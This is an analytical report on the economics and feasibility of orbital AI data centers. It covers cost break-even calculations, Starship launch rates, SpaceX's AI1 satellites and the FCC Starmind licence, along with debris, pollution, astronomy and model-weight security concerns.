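The most favorable published comparison comes from Starcloud's founders, Feilden, Oltean and Johnston (2024), in *Why we should train AI in space*. They list the costs that differ for a 40-megawatt cluster over ten years:

| Item | Ground | Orbit |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity, or solar panels | $140 million | $2 million |
| Launch | None | $5 million |
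| Cooling energy | $7 million | None listed |
| Backup power | $20 million | None |
| Radiation shielding | None | $1.2 million |
| Total | $167 million | $8.2 million |

Orbit appears to be 20 times cheaper, but there are problems in the orbital column. The electricity figure is sound, since 40 megawatts for ten years at 4 cents per kilowatt-hour costs $140 million.

The table assumes that one $5 million launch carries everything. At the paper's price of $30 per kilogram, $5 million would launch about 170 tons, or roughly 4 kilograms per kilowatt. Nvidia's computer for AI1 alone weighs about 4 kilograms per kilowatt, which would leave no mass for panels or radiators. The launch price is also lower than Starship is likely to achieve in its first years.

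The $2 million for panels is based on bare solar cells at 3 cents per watt. Forethought's estimate for finished panels that last five years in orbit comes to about $1.20 per watt of continuous power, or $48 million for the cluster. Feilden and colleagues also assume that the satellite's body costs about as much as a building and that everything lasts ten years.

Changing three of these inputs reverses the result. At 18 kilograms per kilowatt and $100 per kilogram, launching the cluster costs $72 million. Forethought's panels bring the total to $120 million, and replacing the satellites after five years doubles that to $240 million. This is more than the ground total of $167 million, even before including the cost of radiators and satellite bodies.

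Even if the original table were right, it would overstate the percentage customers could save, because it leaves out the chips. At Forethought's price, chips and other IT hardware for 40 megawatts cost about $1 billion, and an operator would probably buy two sets in ten years. Saving $159 million would cut the total bill by about 7%.

Starcloud has since made a more moderate claim. In McKinsey's *The case for data centers in space*, Johnston says orbit becomes competitive when launch costs around $500 per kilogram. He expects infrastructure in orbit to cost less than $5 million per megawatt, compared with $12 million to $15 million on the ground in the United States. His ground figure agrees with that of Nishball and colleagues, but his comparison doesn't account for how long each kind of infrastructure lasts.

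### How cheap a satellite has to be

Turyshev offers a simple condition for matching the ground. Launch price and build cost, both per kilogram, have to satisfy

(launch price + build cost) × mass per kilowatt + communications + operations ≤ ground infrastructure cost per kilowatt.

He assumes that infrastructure on the ground costs $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt, excluding chips. If a satellite has a mass of 40 kilograms per kilowatt, an orbital operator could spend $250 to $1,000 per kilogram to build and launch it before exceeding that cost, ignoring communications and operations. Every $1,000 per kilowatt spent on ground stations and operations lowers this limit by $25 per kilogram. Launch alone on a Falcon 9 at list price would cost more than three times the upper limit of $1,000 per kilogram.

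This condition compares purchase prices. It ignores the ground site's electricity bill, which is unfair to orbit, and it treats a building that lasts 15 years as equal to a satellite that lasts five, which is unfair to the ground. A yearly cost deals with both problems. In the figures from Nishball and colleagues, everything except chips costs about $2,600 per kilowatt per year on the ground. For orbit, the yearly cost is roughly

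0.264 × 1.25 × (launch price per kilogram × kilograms per kilowatt + build cost per kilowatt).

The 0.264 spreads the cost over five years at 10% interest, and the 1.25 pays for the extra satellites needed if 9% of the chips fail each year. Setting the result equal to $2,600 leaves about $7,900 per kilowatt, or $7.90 per watt, to build and launch the satellite. The break-even launch prices are then:

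| Build cost per watt | 10 kg per kilowatt | 18 kg per kilowatt | 40 kg per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $590 | $330 | $150 |
| $5 | $290 | $160 | $73 |
| $8 or more | None | None | None |

A satellite as expensive as today's Starlinks, at $22 per watt, couldn't match costs on the ground even if launches were free. With Starcloud's figures of $5 per watt and 14 kilograms per kilowatt, the break-even launch price is about $200 per kilogram, compared with Johnston's $500.

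Expensive power on the ground makes orbit somewhat more competitive. Nishball and colleagues estimate that electricity from on-site generation costs 11 to 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 17 cents, a data center on the ground costs about $800 more per kilowatt each year, and the break-even price for a satellite that costs $5 per watt and weighs 18 kilograms per kilowatt rises from $160 to about $290.

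Flight control has the opposite effect. Nishball and colleagues expect running costs in orbit to fall to 15 cents per GPU-hour by the mid-2030s, which is still about $700 per kilowatt per year. That would use up $2,100 of the $7,900. The table leaves this cost out because the cost per satellite would fall further in a very large fleet. Leaving it out makes the table's break-even prices somewhat high.

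### Testing a new cost claim

A reader can check most claims about cost in a few minutes:

1. Find out whether the totals include chips. If chips make up three-quarters of the ground cost, a system that costs 50% more without them costs only about 12% more with them.
2. Multiply the launch price (or SpaceX's own cost, for its own satellites) by the mass per kilowatt. Try 40 kilograms per kilowatt as well as the company's figure.
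3. Add the build cost. A company that promises much less than Starlink's $22 per watt should explain which parts it leaves out or makes more cheaply.
4. Multiply the sum by 0.33 to get a yearly cost. This covers a five-year life, interest and failed chips. A claim that relies on a ten-year life needs evidence for it.
5. Compare the result with $2,600 per kilowatt on the ground, or $3,400 for a site with expensive power of its own.
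6. Look for the input with the least evidence behind it, and ask when that evidence could arrive. The claim can't come true earlier.

### Musk's two to three years

In October 2025, Musk estimated that space would be the cheapest place to do AI computing "within 2 to 3 years", as van Berkel reports, which means between October 2027 and October 2028. He assumed a mass of 10 kilograms per kilowatt and no running or maintenance costs. He later repeated the forecast, which would extend the latest date to early 2029.

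Chips cost about $8,300 per kilowatt per year in the figures from Nishball and colleagues, so the full ground cost is about $10,900. The test gives these results for SpaceX:

| Case | Launch cost per kilogram | Kilograms per kilowatt | Build cost per watt | Total compared with the ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 9 and satellites like today's | $1,700 | 40 | $22 | 3.5 times |
| Starship, AI1's target weight, Starlink's build cost | $200 | 18 | $22 | 54% more |
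| The same, with the build cost cut by more than half | $200 | 18 | $10 | 17% more |
| The same, with Starcloud's target build cost | $200 | 18 | $5 | 2% more |
| Musk's weight, Starcloud's target build cost | $200 | 10 | $5 | 3% less |

Musk's claim is true only in the last row, and only by 3%. To reach that result, SpaceX would need to get Starship down to $200 per kilogram, beat its published weight target for AI1 by a wide margin, and build the satellite for less than a quarter of Starlink's cost per watt. The first could happen by 2028, but the other two are unlikely by then because SpaceX doesn't plan to launch its first AI1 until late 2027 and will probably need several generations to bring the cost down, as it did with Starlink.

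Other forecasts give a later date. Forethought estimates that orbit will match the ground on cost in three to five years, which means 2029 to 2031. In the main scenario from Nishball and colleagues, orbit still costs about 30% more in the early 2030s and reaches parity around 2040, even though they assume that engineers solve the radiation and repair problems and that satellites last ten years from 2032.

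They also model an "Elon Musk case", in which the cost of computing in orbit nearly matches the cost on the ground by the early 2030s. This case further assumes that ground construction peaks in 2028, then stays low for decades and becomes more expensive. Orbit catches up sooner largely because computing on Earth costs more.

SpaceX could plausibly get within 20% of the cost of a data center on the ground in the early 2030s, with a build cost of around $10 per watt. Its competitors would find that harder. At SpaceX's current margin, a company with an otherwise identical satellite would pay $800 per kilogram for launch when SpaceX paid $200. Its total cost would be about 50% above the ground's, compared with 17% for SpaceX.

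## How fast satellites could be built and launched

Lower costs would make companies want orbital data centers, but rockets and factories determine how many reach orbit. The launch side comes down to a formula:

gigawatts per year = launches per year × tons per launch ÷ (1,000 × kilograms per kilowatt)

Forethought assumes 150 tons per launch, which may be too high. SpaceX's prospectus gives 100 tons for a fully reusable Starship, according to the venture capitalist Tunguz, and a flight to a dawn-dusk orbit would carry about a third less, or roughly 67 tons. One gigawatt of compute takes this many launches:

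| Mass per kilowatt | 150 tons per launch | 100 tons | 67 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kg, Musk's goal | 67 | 100 | 149 |
| 18 kg, AI1 at average power | 120 | 180 | 269 |
| 20.5 kg, Google's figure for a Starlink v2 mini | 137 | 205 | 306 |
| About 41 kg, Forethought's slow scenario | 274 | 411 | 613 |

SpaceX eventually wants to launch 100 gigawatts a year. Musk has said 100 gigawatts of compute in space may be possible by 2030, as Uko reported in *SpaceX unveils 11-million-square-foot Gigasat factory* (2026). Even at 10 kilograms per kilowatt and 150 tons per flight, launching that much in a year would take almost 6,700 flights, or 18 a day. At AI1's target weight and the prospectus's payload, it would take 49 flights a day.

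Starship's flight in November 2026 carried 26 Starlink V3 satellites, each weighing about as much as an AI1 is expected to. If they had been AI1s, the flight would have added about 3 megawatts, and a gigawatt would take 320 such flights. *Starship Flight 15* (David, 2026) reports that SpaceX equates the 26 satellites with roughly ten Falcon 9 launches, but that figure compares internet capacity. By weight, they equal about three launches.

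### How often Starship flies

SpaceX had launched Starship four times in 2026 by early December and hoped to launch it once more that year. That would only match its annual record of five launches, as reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *SpaceX计划将得州星舰发射频次提升至每年456次，正接受美国政府审查* (2026).

Falcon rockets fly far more often but carry much less per flight. SpaceX launched 165 missions in 2025, up from 61 in 2022, according to Tunguz. It has launched about 7,400 tons since 2023, according to its prospectus, as reported by Fortune (2026). At AI1's target weight, those three-plus years of launches, on the busiest schedule in history, would have put about 0.4 gigawatts of compute in orbit.

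For a reusable rocket, the launch rate depends on the number of vehicles and how soon each can fly again:

launches per year = ships in service × 365 ÷ days between flights of the same ship

Launching a gigawatt of capacity a year doesn't require a large fleet. If it takes 180 launches, five ships would be enough if each flew every nine days. Forethought gives nine days as SpaceX's fastest turnaround so far, for a Falcon. If each ship needed a month between flights, 15 would be enough.

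A nine-day turnaround will be harder for a Starship upper stage than for a Falcon booster, which lands minutes after launch and never reaches orbital speed. The ship on Flight 15 stayed in space for about 22 hours because it had to wait for Earth's rotation to bring the launch tower back under its orbit. A ship that flew every day on that schedule would have about two hours on the ground for inspection, loading, stacking and refueling. SpaceX's target of three flights a day therefore looks realistic only for boosters.

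### How many launches regulators allow

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) licenses US launches and limits how many each site can host. Forethought's May 2026 study put the total for Starship at 145 a year: 25 at Starbase in Texas, 44 at Launch Complex 39A in Florida, and 76 at nearby Space Launch Complex 37. At 100 tons per flight, those launches could carry 0.4 to 0.8 gigawatts of satellites a year.

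SpaceX cannot yet carry out all 145 launches, and the total is 69 without the 76 proposed for Complex 37. Those 76 were still part of a licence application in October, as Bower reported in *Proposal* (2026), and the FAA is preparing a further environmental study of the site. The FAA published its final environmental decision on Launch Complex 39A in February 2026, according to Jspace News' *FAA extends Starbase comments on SpaceX Starship plan* (2026).

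SpaceX has asked to raise the Starbase limit from 25 to 100 launches a year, and then to 456 "within several years", according to the FAA's *Notice of Intent to Prepare a Programmatic Environmental Impact Statement* (2026). The FAA is still collecting comments on what its review should study and has not published a draft. If it approved everything, the three sites could host 576 launches a year, enough for 1.4 to 3.2 gigawatts at 100 tons per flight.

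The larger Starbase limit may do little for AI satellites directly. Under the proposal, rockets would leave Starbase heading between 40 and 115 degrees clockwise from north, or roughly northeast to east-southeast. Those directions lead to orbits tilted up to about 55 degrees from the equator, but a dawn-dusk orbit is tilted about 98 degrees. A rocket can turn after liftoff, but turning that far would take away much or all of its payload capacity. SpaceX would probably launch AI1s from Florida, where Falcon 9s have flown south along the coast to polar orbits since 2020. Starbase could still help by taking over Starlink launches, which would free pads in Florida.

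A dawn-dusk orbit also limits launches to around six in the morning and six in the evening, when the launch site passes under the orbit and a rocket can enter it efficiently. If each of these windows lasted two hours, 18 launches a day would mean one every 13 minutes while the windows were open. SpaceX could widen the windows by accepting orbits in which satellites spend more time in shadow.

A shortage of working rockets will limit SpaceX's launch rate long before airspace does, since the company has flown Starship only four times this year. SpaceX has told the FAA that airspace rules, rather than rockets, keep it from reaching 10,000 launches a year, according to TecStudio's *SpaceX diz à FAA que regras de espaço aéreo, e não foguetes* (2026). Airspace would be a problem at that rate, because airlines have to route around each launch and around areas where debris could fall.

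Launch rules could loosen before SpaceX reaches the current limits. In July 2026 the FAA proposed easing environmental reviews of commercial launches (Pawlyk, *FAA seeks to ease environmental reviews for commercial space launches*, 2026). The proposal would waive specified requirements under 13 federal laws (Space Daily, *When the FAA proposed letting commercial rocket licenses bypass specified requirements*, 2026). SpaceX also plans to spend up to $100 billion on a launch site in southern Louisiana, IT之家 reports. Forethought thinks launch limits more likely than not won't block orbital data centers, but it estimates that the limit of 145 launches a year would have to rise at least 35-fold for them to become a large share of computing.

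### Forethought's slow and fast scenarios

Forethought offers two scenarios as rough lower and upper bounds and says it is especially unsure about them. In the slow scenario, Starship isn't quickly and reliably reusable until mid-2030. By 2031, three Gigabays, the buildings where SpaceX assembles Starships, have produced 18 ships. Each ship flies every six days, which gives 18 × 365 ÷ 6 = 1,095 launches in 2031, carrying about 4 gigawatts of satellite capacity in total.

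In the fast scenario, SpaceX achieves rapid reuse by 2027, adds two Gigabays by the end of that year, and has at least 48 ships by early 2028. With a one-day turnaround, the fleet makes more than 10,000 flights in 2028, and up to 100 gigawatts are running by the end of 2030. At the slow scenario's weight per kilowatt, 100 gigawatts would take about 27,000 launches, so the fleet would have to keep up its 2028 pace for almost three years.

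Seven months after Forethought published them, the main assumptions stand like this:

| Scenario | Assumption | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Starship deploys Starlink V3s in 2026 | Met, on September 28 and November 13 |
| Fast | Rapid reuse by 2027 | Open: SpaceX has caught one upper stage and reflown none |
| Fast | 48 ships by early 2028, each flying daily | Far off: the best turnaround is nine days, for a Falcon |
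| Fast | More than 10,000 launches in 2028 | Far off: four launches so far in 2026 |
| Slow | Rapid reuse by mid-2030 | On course, and possibly ahead |
| Slow | Six-day turnaround in 2031 | Untested |
| Slow | 1,095 launches in 2031 | Nearly twice the 576 a year in all current approvals and requests |

The fast scenario is no longer believable because it requires about 2,000 times as many launches in 2028 as in 2026. Ship production is the least demanding part of the scenario. Four buildings would each produce one ship a month, while Boeing builds about 40 of its 737s a month. SpaceX was aiming to finish the two Gigabays now under construction, in Texas and Florida, by the end of 2026.

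The slow scenario is more optimistic than its name suggests. To make 1,095 launches in a year with only 18 ships, SpaceX would have to fly each ship about 61 times, while the most-used Falcon booster has made 35 flights in total. If each Starship lasted 25 flights, as Forethought assumes in its own estimate of a $51-per-kilogram launch cost, those launches would use up 44 ships. SpaceX would also have to nearly triple its launch rate every year to go from five launches in 2026 to 1,095 in 2031.

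### From 2,500 Starlinks to 8,300 AI1s

A gigawatt of compute takes about 8,300 AI1 satellites averaging 120 kilowatts each. Musk wants to reach "roughly an annualized rate of a gigawatt per year" by the end of 2027, according to TechRadar's *Say hello to Elon Musk's mega new SpaceX facility* (2026). That rate is about 23 satellites a day. It is easier to reach than a full year's output, because SpaceX could claim it after a single week at that pace in December.

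SpaceX has more experience of mass-producing satellites than anyone else. It launched roughly 2,500 Starlinks in 2025, or about seven a day, according to Forethought. But AI1s are much larger. If each Starlink weighed 575 kilograms and produced 28 kilowatts, as Google estimates for a v2 mini, a gigawatt of AI1s would weigh about 12 times as much as those 2,500 satellites and carry about 18 times as much solar power. SpaceX also took almost seven years from its first large Starlink launch to put 10,000 Starlinks into orbit.

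In Miami Herald's *Elon Musk shows detailed design of AI data center satellite*, Musk argues that "the easier one to design for is the AI satellite" because it doesn't need a Starlink's complicated antennas. An AI1 does leave out one of the hardest parts of a Starlink, but its 110-square-meter liquid-filled radiator and the electronics that deliver 150 kilowatts to a single rack are also hard to build. Forethought notes that nobody has a mass-production line for this kind of hardware, but it doesn't expect manufacturing to be a major bottleneck because companies have several years to prepare while Starship matures.

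SpaceX plans to build the satellites at Gigasat, a planned 11-million-square-foot factory in Bastrop, Texas, more than ten times the size of its Starfactory. Gigasat will also make solar components, circuit boards and communications equipment. TechRadar reports that SpaceX plans to start solar production before putting up the main satellite building. That order makes a rate of 23 satellites a day by the end of 2027 hard to believe. Even if the building goes up as quickly as Tesla's Shanghai car factory, which took 168 working days, a new production line usually takes many months to reach full speed.

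SpaceX's other statements suggest a slower start. The company said in its prospectus that it would begin deploying AI satellites "as early as 2028", according to Fortune. Gwynne Shotwell, its chief operating officer, has since said that the first AI1s will fly at the end of 2027 and that SpaceX will test computing hardware on Starlink satellites before then, as 胡 reported in *SpaceX获首张“太空数据中心许可证”，马斯克太空算力愿景更近了* (2026). On its website, SpaceX promises "thousands of AI satellites starting as soon as late 2027", but does not say how long it will take to deploy thousands.

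### Panels, radiators and lasers

SpaceX has planned more openly for solar cells than for any other part of the supply chain. A gigawatt of AI1 compute needs 1.25 gigawatts of panels, or 1.6 gigawatts by Forethought's sizing, which allows for aging. SpaceX has filed for permits to build a plant in Bastrop that would make ten gigawatts of cells a year, five on each of its two floors, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX Aims to Build 10-Gigawatt Solar Factory Near Austin* (2026). At full output, the plant would make enough cells for six to eight gigawatts of compute a year.

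If the plant is late, SpaceX could buy silicon cells, because factories worldwide already make several hundred gigawatts of them a year for use on the ground. Traditional spacecraft cells are too expensive at this scale, since enough for one gigawatt of AI1s would cost more than $60 billion. Building cheap cells into lightweight, folding arrays that survive a launch is harder than getting the cells, and each gigawatt needs about five square kilometers of arrays.

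Radiators look like a bigger risk. Making 23 AI1s a day would require about 2,500 square meters of radiator a day, almost eight times the area Nishball and colleagues give for the Space Station's entire system. Nobody has yet mass-produced radiators as light as AI1 needs. TechRadar's list of Gigasat's production lines doesn't include radiators, although SpaceX could make them as part of the satellites.

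Production of laser terminals would need a smaller increase. Each Starlink carries three, so last year's satellites used about 7,500. If each AI1 carries two or three, a gigawatt of them will need 17,000 to 25,000. SpaceX already makes these terminals for itself and for customers such as Starcloud, so it would need to raise existing production to two or three times its current level. A gigawatt of AI1s also needs about 600,000 GPUs, and Forethought expects chips to become a tighter limit than launches.

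Starcloud and Google would start far behind, because neither has a satellite factory on this scale and both must buy their launches.

### Replacing a fifth of the fleet every year

AI1 satellites should last about five years, so a fleet launched at a steady rate can't grow beyond about five years' worth of launches. At a gigawatt a year, the fleet would stop growing at about five gigawatts, and every new satellite after that would replace an old one.

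| Fleet in orbit | AI1 satellites | Replacements per year | Launches per year at 100 tons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt | 8,300 | 1,700 | 36 |
| 10 gigawatts | 83,000 | 17,000 | 360 |
| 100 gigawatts | 830,000 | 167,000 | 3,600 |
| 120 gigawatts, the full licence | 1 million | 200,000 | 4,300 |

Replacing old satellites wouldn't slow the fleet's early growth, since satellites launched in 2028 won't need replacing until about 2033. But once the fleet reached 100 gigawatts, SpaceX would need ten launches and more than 450 new satellites every day to keep it at full strength. If satellites lasted ten years instead of five, both numbers would halve, though the oldest chips would be far out of date.

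### How much could reach orbit by 2030

Starship's growth rate matters more to the total in 2030 than any single assumption about the satellites. Suppose SpaceX flies five times in 2026 and that every flight in 2030 carries 100 tons of AI satellites:

| Growth in launches each year | Launches in 2030 | Added in 2030 at 18 kg per kilowatt | At 40 kg per kilowatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 80 | 0.4 GW | 0.2 GW |
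| Tripling | 405 | 2.3 GW | 1.0 GW |
| Six times | 6,480 | 36 GW | 16 GW |

To launch 100 gigawatts in 2030, SpaceX would need to increase Starship flights roughly sixfold each year, even with Musk's target of 10 kilograms per kilowatt and 150 tons per flight. No large rocket's launch rate has grown that fast. SpaceX's total launches rose by 61% in 2023, 42% in 2024 and 19% in 2025, according to Tunguz's figures. Starship flights could grow faster because they start from such a low number and because SpaceX would recover the whole rocket, so doubling or tripling each year is plausible.

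The table still makes the orbital plan look easier than it is, because Starship also has to launch Starlinks and refuel Moon landers for NASA, and flights to a dawn-dusk orbit carry less than 100 tons. A reasonable forecast for 2030 is therefore 0.1 to 1.5 gigawatts, with about half a gigawatt most likely.

SpaceX is adding computing much faster on the ground than in orbit. *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reports that the company now plans about 13 gigawatts of ground-based data centers in 2027 and already has 3.6 gigawatts under construction. If Starship's launches tripled every year and every flight from 2028 carried AI1 satellites at their target weight, SpaceX would have put about 3.3 gigawatts into orbit by the end of 2030.

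## Licences, collisions, pollution and security

Regulators could cap an orbital data center fleet even if it worked and paid for itself. In its first decision on such a fleet, on November 25, 2026, the FCC gave SpaceX conditional permission for up to one million Starmind satellites.

### What the licence requires

Smith (2026), in *FCC Approves Elon Musk’s One Million Orbital Data Centers*, lists the four deadlines in the order. The last column assumes that every satellite is an AI1 with an average load of 120 kilowatts:

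| Deadline | Satellites in orbit | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| November 2033 | 1 | 120 kilowatts |
| November 2035 | 100,000 | 12 gigawatts |
| November 2038 | 500,000 | 60 gigawatts |
| November 2040 | 1 million | 120 gigawatts |

These deadlines set the minimum SpaceX must launch and don't predict how much it will launch. The FCC sets them so that a company can't claim radio frequencies and leave them unused while others wait. An operator that misses a deadline normally loses permission for the satellites it hasn't launched, though it can ask for more time. SpaceX would meet the deadlines until November 2035 if it had a single satellite in orbit by November 2033.

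The final deadline would be extremely hard to meet. If satellites last five years, few of those launched before November 2035 will still be working in November 2040, so SpaceX would have to launch nearly all of the million in between, about 200,000 a year. Regulators have approved, or SpaceX has requested, a total of 576 Starship launches a year. These could sustain a fleet of only about 16 gigawatts if each flight carried 100 tons and the satellites met AI1's target weight. The licence's cap on satellites is therefore unlikely to limit the fleet's growth.

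The other terms are stricter. EconoTimes' *FCC Conditionally Approves SpaceX Plan for Up to 1 Million Orbital* (2026) reports that SpaceX asked for altitudes up to 2,000 kilometers and got 500 to 1,002. The satellites must communicate mainly by laser. According to CircleID's *FCC Authorizes SpaceX’s Million-Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*, they can use radio only as a backup and in emergencies, and must stop transmitting if they interfere with other operators. The licence runs for 15 years from the day SpaceX certifies that its first satellite works. If that happens in late 2027, the licence will expire about two years after the deadline for the full fleet.

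In January 2026, the FCC was much more cautious about Starlink than it was ten months later, when it approved a million satellites of a kind that has never flown. It approved 7,500 more second-generation Starlinks, for a total of 15,000, but put off a decision on the other half of SpaceX's request. It said the satellites were still largely unproven in orbit and raised safety concerns about higher altitudes, according to Outlook Business' *FCC Clears 7,500 more Starlink Gen2 Satellites*. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Approves 7,500 More Starlink Gen2 Satellites* reports that more than 5,000 second-generation Starlinks were already flying.

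### One federal licence and many local permits

SpaceX applied on January 30 and waited just under ten months for permission covering 120 gigawatts. A one-gigawatt data center on the ground may need zoning approval, air-quality permits for its turbines, water rights and a grid agreement, and local residents can challenge most of these. Forethought counts lighter permitting among orbit's advantages.

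The FCC may approve later applications even faster. In July 2026 it adopted criteria under which it presumes that certain applications serve the public interest (Breaking Defense, 2026). *To ODC or not to ODC* (Shi and Christensen, 2026) lists nine companies with plans for orbital data centers, five of them American. The FCC is still reviewing the other US applications it has received.

Even with its data centers in orbit, SpaceX still needs local permits for its satellite and solar factories in Texas, and environmental reviews for its launch sites. Neighbors who object to rocket noise can slow those reviews, much as they would slow a data center. But one launch site can serve many gigawatts of orbital computing, so SpaceX faces fewer of these disputes. Opponents of the Starmind licence can also ask the FCC to reconsider it, or challenge it in court.

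### Crowding in the dawn-dusk orbit

The dawn-dusk orbit has limited room because satellites in it must stay close to the line between day and night. At an altitude of 600 kilometers, one ring around Earth is about 43,800 kilometers long. A million satellites in that ring would be 44 meters apart, and an AI1 satellite is 70 meters wide.

SpaceX would therefore have to stack rings at different altitudes. With one ring for every kilometer of the approved altitude range, each ring would hold about 2,000 satellites, roughly 22 kilometers apart. A satellite would pass any given point on the ring every three seconds. The licence allows six sets of altitudes and orbital tilts, so some of the fleet could fly outside the dawn-dusk band, but rivals also plan to use that band.

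Satellites in the same ring travel in the same direction at the same speed, so they approach one another slowly. Crossing traffic is more dangerous. Smith explains that a dawn-dusk satellite can cross the equator heading north at either six in the morning or six in the evening. If two operators chose opposite directions at the same altitude, their satellites would meet over the equator almost head-on, at about 15 kilometers per second. The operators could agree on one direction or on separate altitudes, but no international traffic authority exists to make them.

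When tracking data show that a satellite may hit another object, its operator can fire its thrusters to change its path slightly. SpaceX reported about 144,000 such maneuvers in the six months to May 2025, when it had roughly 7,000 Starlinks in orbit. That is about 40 a year per satellite. At the same rate, a million satellites would together need more than one maneuver every second.

The true number could be higher or lower. SpaceX can arrange its own satellites so that their paths rarely cross, but it can't control other fleets, and the number of possible encounters between two fleets grows with the size of both. The FCC's July reform requires operators to share tracking data, which should help, but it won't cover foreign military satellites. Marcy (2026) warns in *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* that governments keep many of those satellites secret.

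### How one collision could lead to others

Low Earth orbit already holds more than a million pieces of debris between one and ten centimeters across, according to Marcy. A one-kilogram piece that hits a satellite at 10 kilometers per second delivers 50 million joules, about as much energy as 12 kilograms of TNT.

By a common rule of thumb, a satellite breaks up completely if an impact delivers more than 40 joules per gram of its mass. Breaking up a two-ton AI1 would take an object of about 1.7 kilograms at 10 kilometers per second, or less than half that mass in a near head-on collision. Smaller pieces would do less damage because most of the satellite's area is thin panel, which a fragment would usually pass straight through.

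Such punctures could be fairly common. If a million fragments were spread evenly through low Earth orbit, an AI1 with about 700 square meters of panels and radiator would be hit about once every 11 years. The rate should be several times lower near 500 kilometers, where air drag clears debris, and higher in the upper part of SpaceX's approved range.

A complete breakup is much worse because it can produce thousands of fragments, which spread around the orbit and hit other satellites, creating more fragments. This chain reaction is called the Kessler syndrome. In Marcy's worst case, millions of fragments fill the region between 500 and 600 kilometers in altitude, and nobody has a practical way to remove them.

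How long debris stays in orbit depends largely on altitude. Atmospheric drag brings most debris at 500 kilometers down within years, but debris at 1,000 kilometers can stay up for centuries. SpaceX is now lowering about 4,400 Starlink satellites from 550 to 480 kilometers for safety, according to *SpaceX gets FCC permission to launch another 7,500 Starlink satellites*. That decision makes an AI fleet at 1,000 kilometers harder to justify.

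In tight formations like Google's, van Berkel points out, debris from one damaged satellite could also set off a cascade of collisions among its neighbors. Satellites 100 to 200 meters apart would have no time to move out of the way.

Starlink's record is SpaceX's best answer to these concerns. SpaceX has launched more than 10,000 Starlink satellites, and none is known to have collided with another satellite. Particle News reports that the FCC cited only two disposal failures in the first year of second-generation Starlinks. Amazon and Viasat, the companies that objected to Starmind over debris, compete with Starlink.

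The record supports a one-gigawatt fleet of about 8,300 AI1s, fewer than the number of Starlinks SpaceX has already launched. Each AI1 would be a larger target, with almost seven times the panel area of a current Starlink once the radiator is included. The record is much weaker evidence about a fleet of a million satellites. If 200,000 retired each year and only one in a thousand failed before it could steer itself down, 200 more dead satellites would drift through the fleet every year.

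### Burning satellites in the atmosphere

Operators usually dispose of satellites in low orbit by letting them burn up in the atmosphere. Satellites contain a lot of aluminum, which turns into tiny particles of aluminum oxide. Van Berkel describes a simulation by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration that assumed 10,000 tons of material re-enter each year. In the simulation, the particles gathered 10 to 30 kilometers up, mostly outside the tropics, and changed the temperature of the upper atmosphere by as much as 1.5 degrees.

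The simulation also produced a weaker ozone hole in spring, though aluminum oxide may speed up reactions in which chlorine destroys ozone. More importantly, 10,000 tons a year was enough to change the atmosphere measurably.

An orbital fleet would soon exceed the simulation's 10,000 tons a year. If satellites last five years, each gigawatt of capacity would send 3,600 tons a year into the atmosphere at AI1's target weight, or 8,000 tons at 40 kilograms per kilowatt. So a fleet kept at one to three gigawatts would match the simulation. The full million AI1s would add about 430,000 tons a year, 43 times as much. Van Berkel compares the simulation with Musk's long-term goal of launching one to ten million tons a year, 100 to 1,000 times the simulated amount.

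Multiplying the temperature change by 43 would be unreliable, because the effects may not grow in proportion and AI1 will contain silicon, copper and probably carbon fiber as well as aluminum. But the gap is large enough to make pollution a plausible limit on a fleet of tens of gigawatts. That limit would come late, since satellites launched in 2030 won't burn up until about 2035. By then a new rule could stop further launches, but the satellites already in low orbit would still have to come down.

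SpaceX has asked for an exemption that would let it dispose of some satellites in other ways, and the FCC has put off deciding on the request. Moving dead satellites to a higher orbit, for example, would reduce pollution but leave large objects in space for centuries.

Launches also pollute, though they would release much less carbon dioxide than generating the same power from gas. At Forethought's figure of 4,500 tons of propellant per Starship, each launch would burn nearly 1,000 tons of methane and release about 2,700 tons of carbon dioxide. Launching a gigawatt on 180 flights would therefore release about 0.5 million tons, while a gas plant supplying a gigawatt for five years would release around 17 million.

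Rockets also release soot, water vapor and nitrogen oxides high in the atmosphere, where they last longer and do more harm than at ground level. Starship's methane engines should make less soot than Falcon 9's kerosene engines, but the effect of these emissions from several thousand flights a year is much less certain than the carbon total.

### The astronomers' objection

Astronomers object to Starmind because its satellites would reflect sunlight into telescopes. Marcy calculates that a solar array four kilometers on each side would look almost as wide as the full Moon and be several times brighter than Venus. This estimate applies to a giant station like the one Starcloud first proposed, not to the satellites the FCC approved.

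Marcy's method also gives an estimate for AI1. Current Starlinks, with about 105 square meters of panel, are just too faint to see without a telescope. An AI1 has almost six times the panel area, which would make it about two magnitudes brighter and visible to the naked eye under a dark sky.

When a dawn-dusk ring at 600 kilometers passes overhead around sunset, about an eighth of it is above the horizon. If all million satellites flew in that ring, more than 100,000 would be in the sky at once, compared with a few thousand visible stars. A one-gigawatt fleet would have about 1,000 in the sky. The ring would sink below the western horizon within about 90 minutes and return before dawn, so the middle of the night would stay clear at most latitudes. Near the poles, some satellites would remain in view all night.

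SpaceX can dim the satellites, as it did with Starlink. Scientific American reports that in a simulation by the engineer Shane Ross, based on a study by the astronomer Aaron Boley and colleagues, Starlink's level of dimming changes the fleet from bright bands to faint points that are barely visible to people on the ground. The effect on telescopes would still be severe, especially in Antarctica. Dimming doesn't help infrared or radio astronomers much either. Van Berkel notes that each satellite would give off its waste heat as infrared light, and that radio telescopes already pick up unintended signals from Starlinks.

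The American Astronomical Society said it was "disheartened and dismayed" by the FCC's approval. According to Broadband Breakfast, the FCC considered astronomers' concerns when it approved more Starlinks in January. But Smith reports that in the Starmind order, the FCC held that effects on astronomy and the environment were outside its jurisdiction. The society replied that no other licensing agency can take its concerns into account. For now, the main obstacles to a very bright or very polluting fleet would be a new law, a court ruling or pressure from other countries.

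### Stealing a model and attacking a satellite

Forethought thinks orbital data centers may be more secure against theft of model weights, the file of parameters that training produces. The weights are a company's most valuable AI secret, and anyone who copies the file can run the model. On the ground, a thief could bribe a technician or break into a building, but neither works in orbit.

Running inference in orbit would give model weights only limited protection from theft, because the largest training runs and the original weights will stay on the ground, where a thief could reach them. A company would also have to send thousands of copies to orbit through its own computers and ground stations. A hacker could attack those systems or tamper with a satellite before launch. Strong encryption would help, as it does on the ground.

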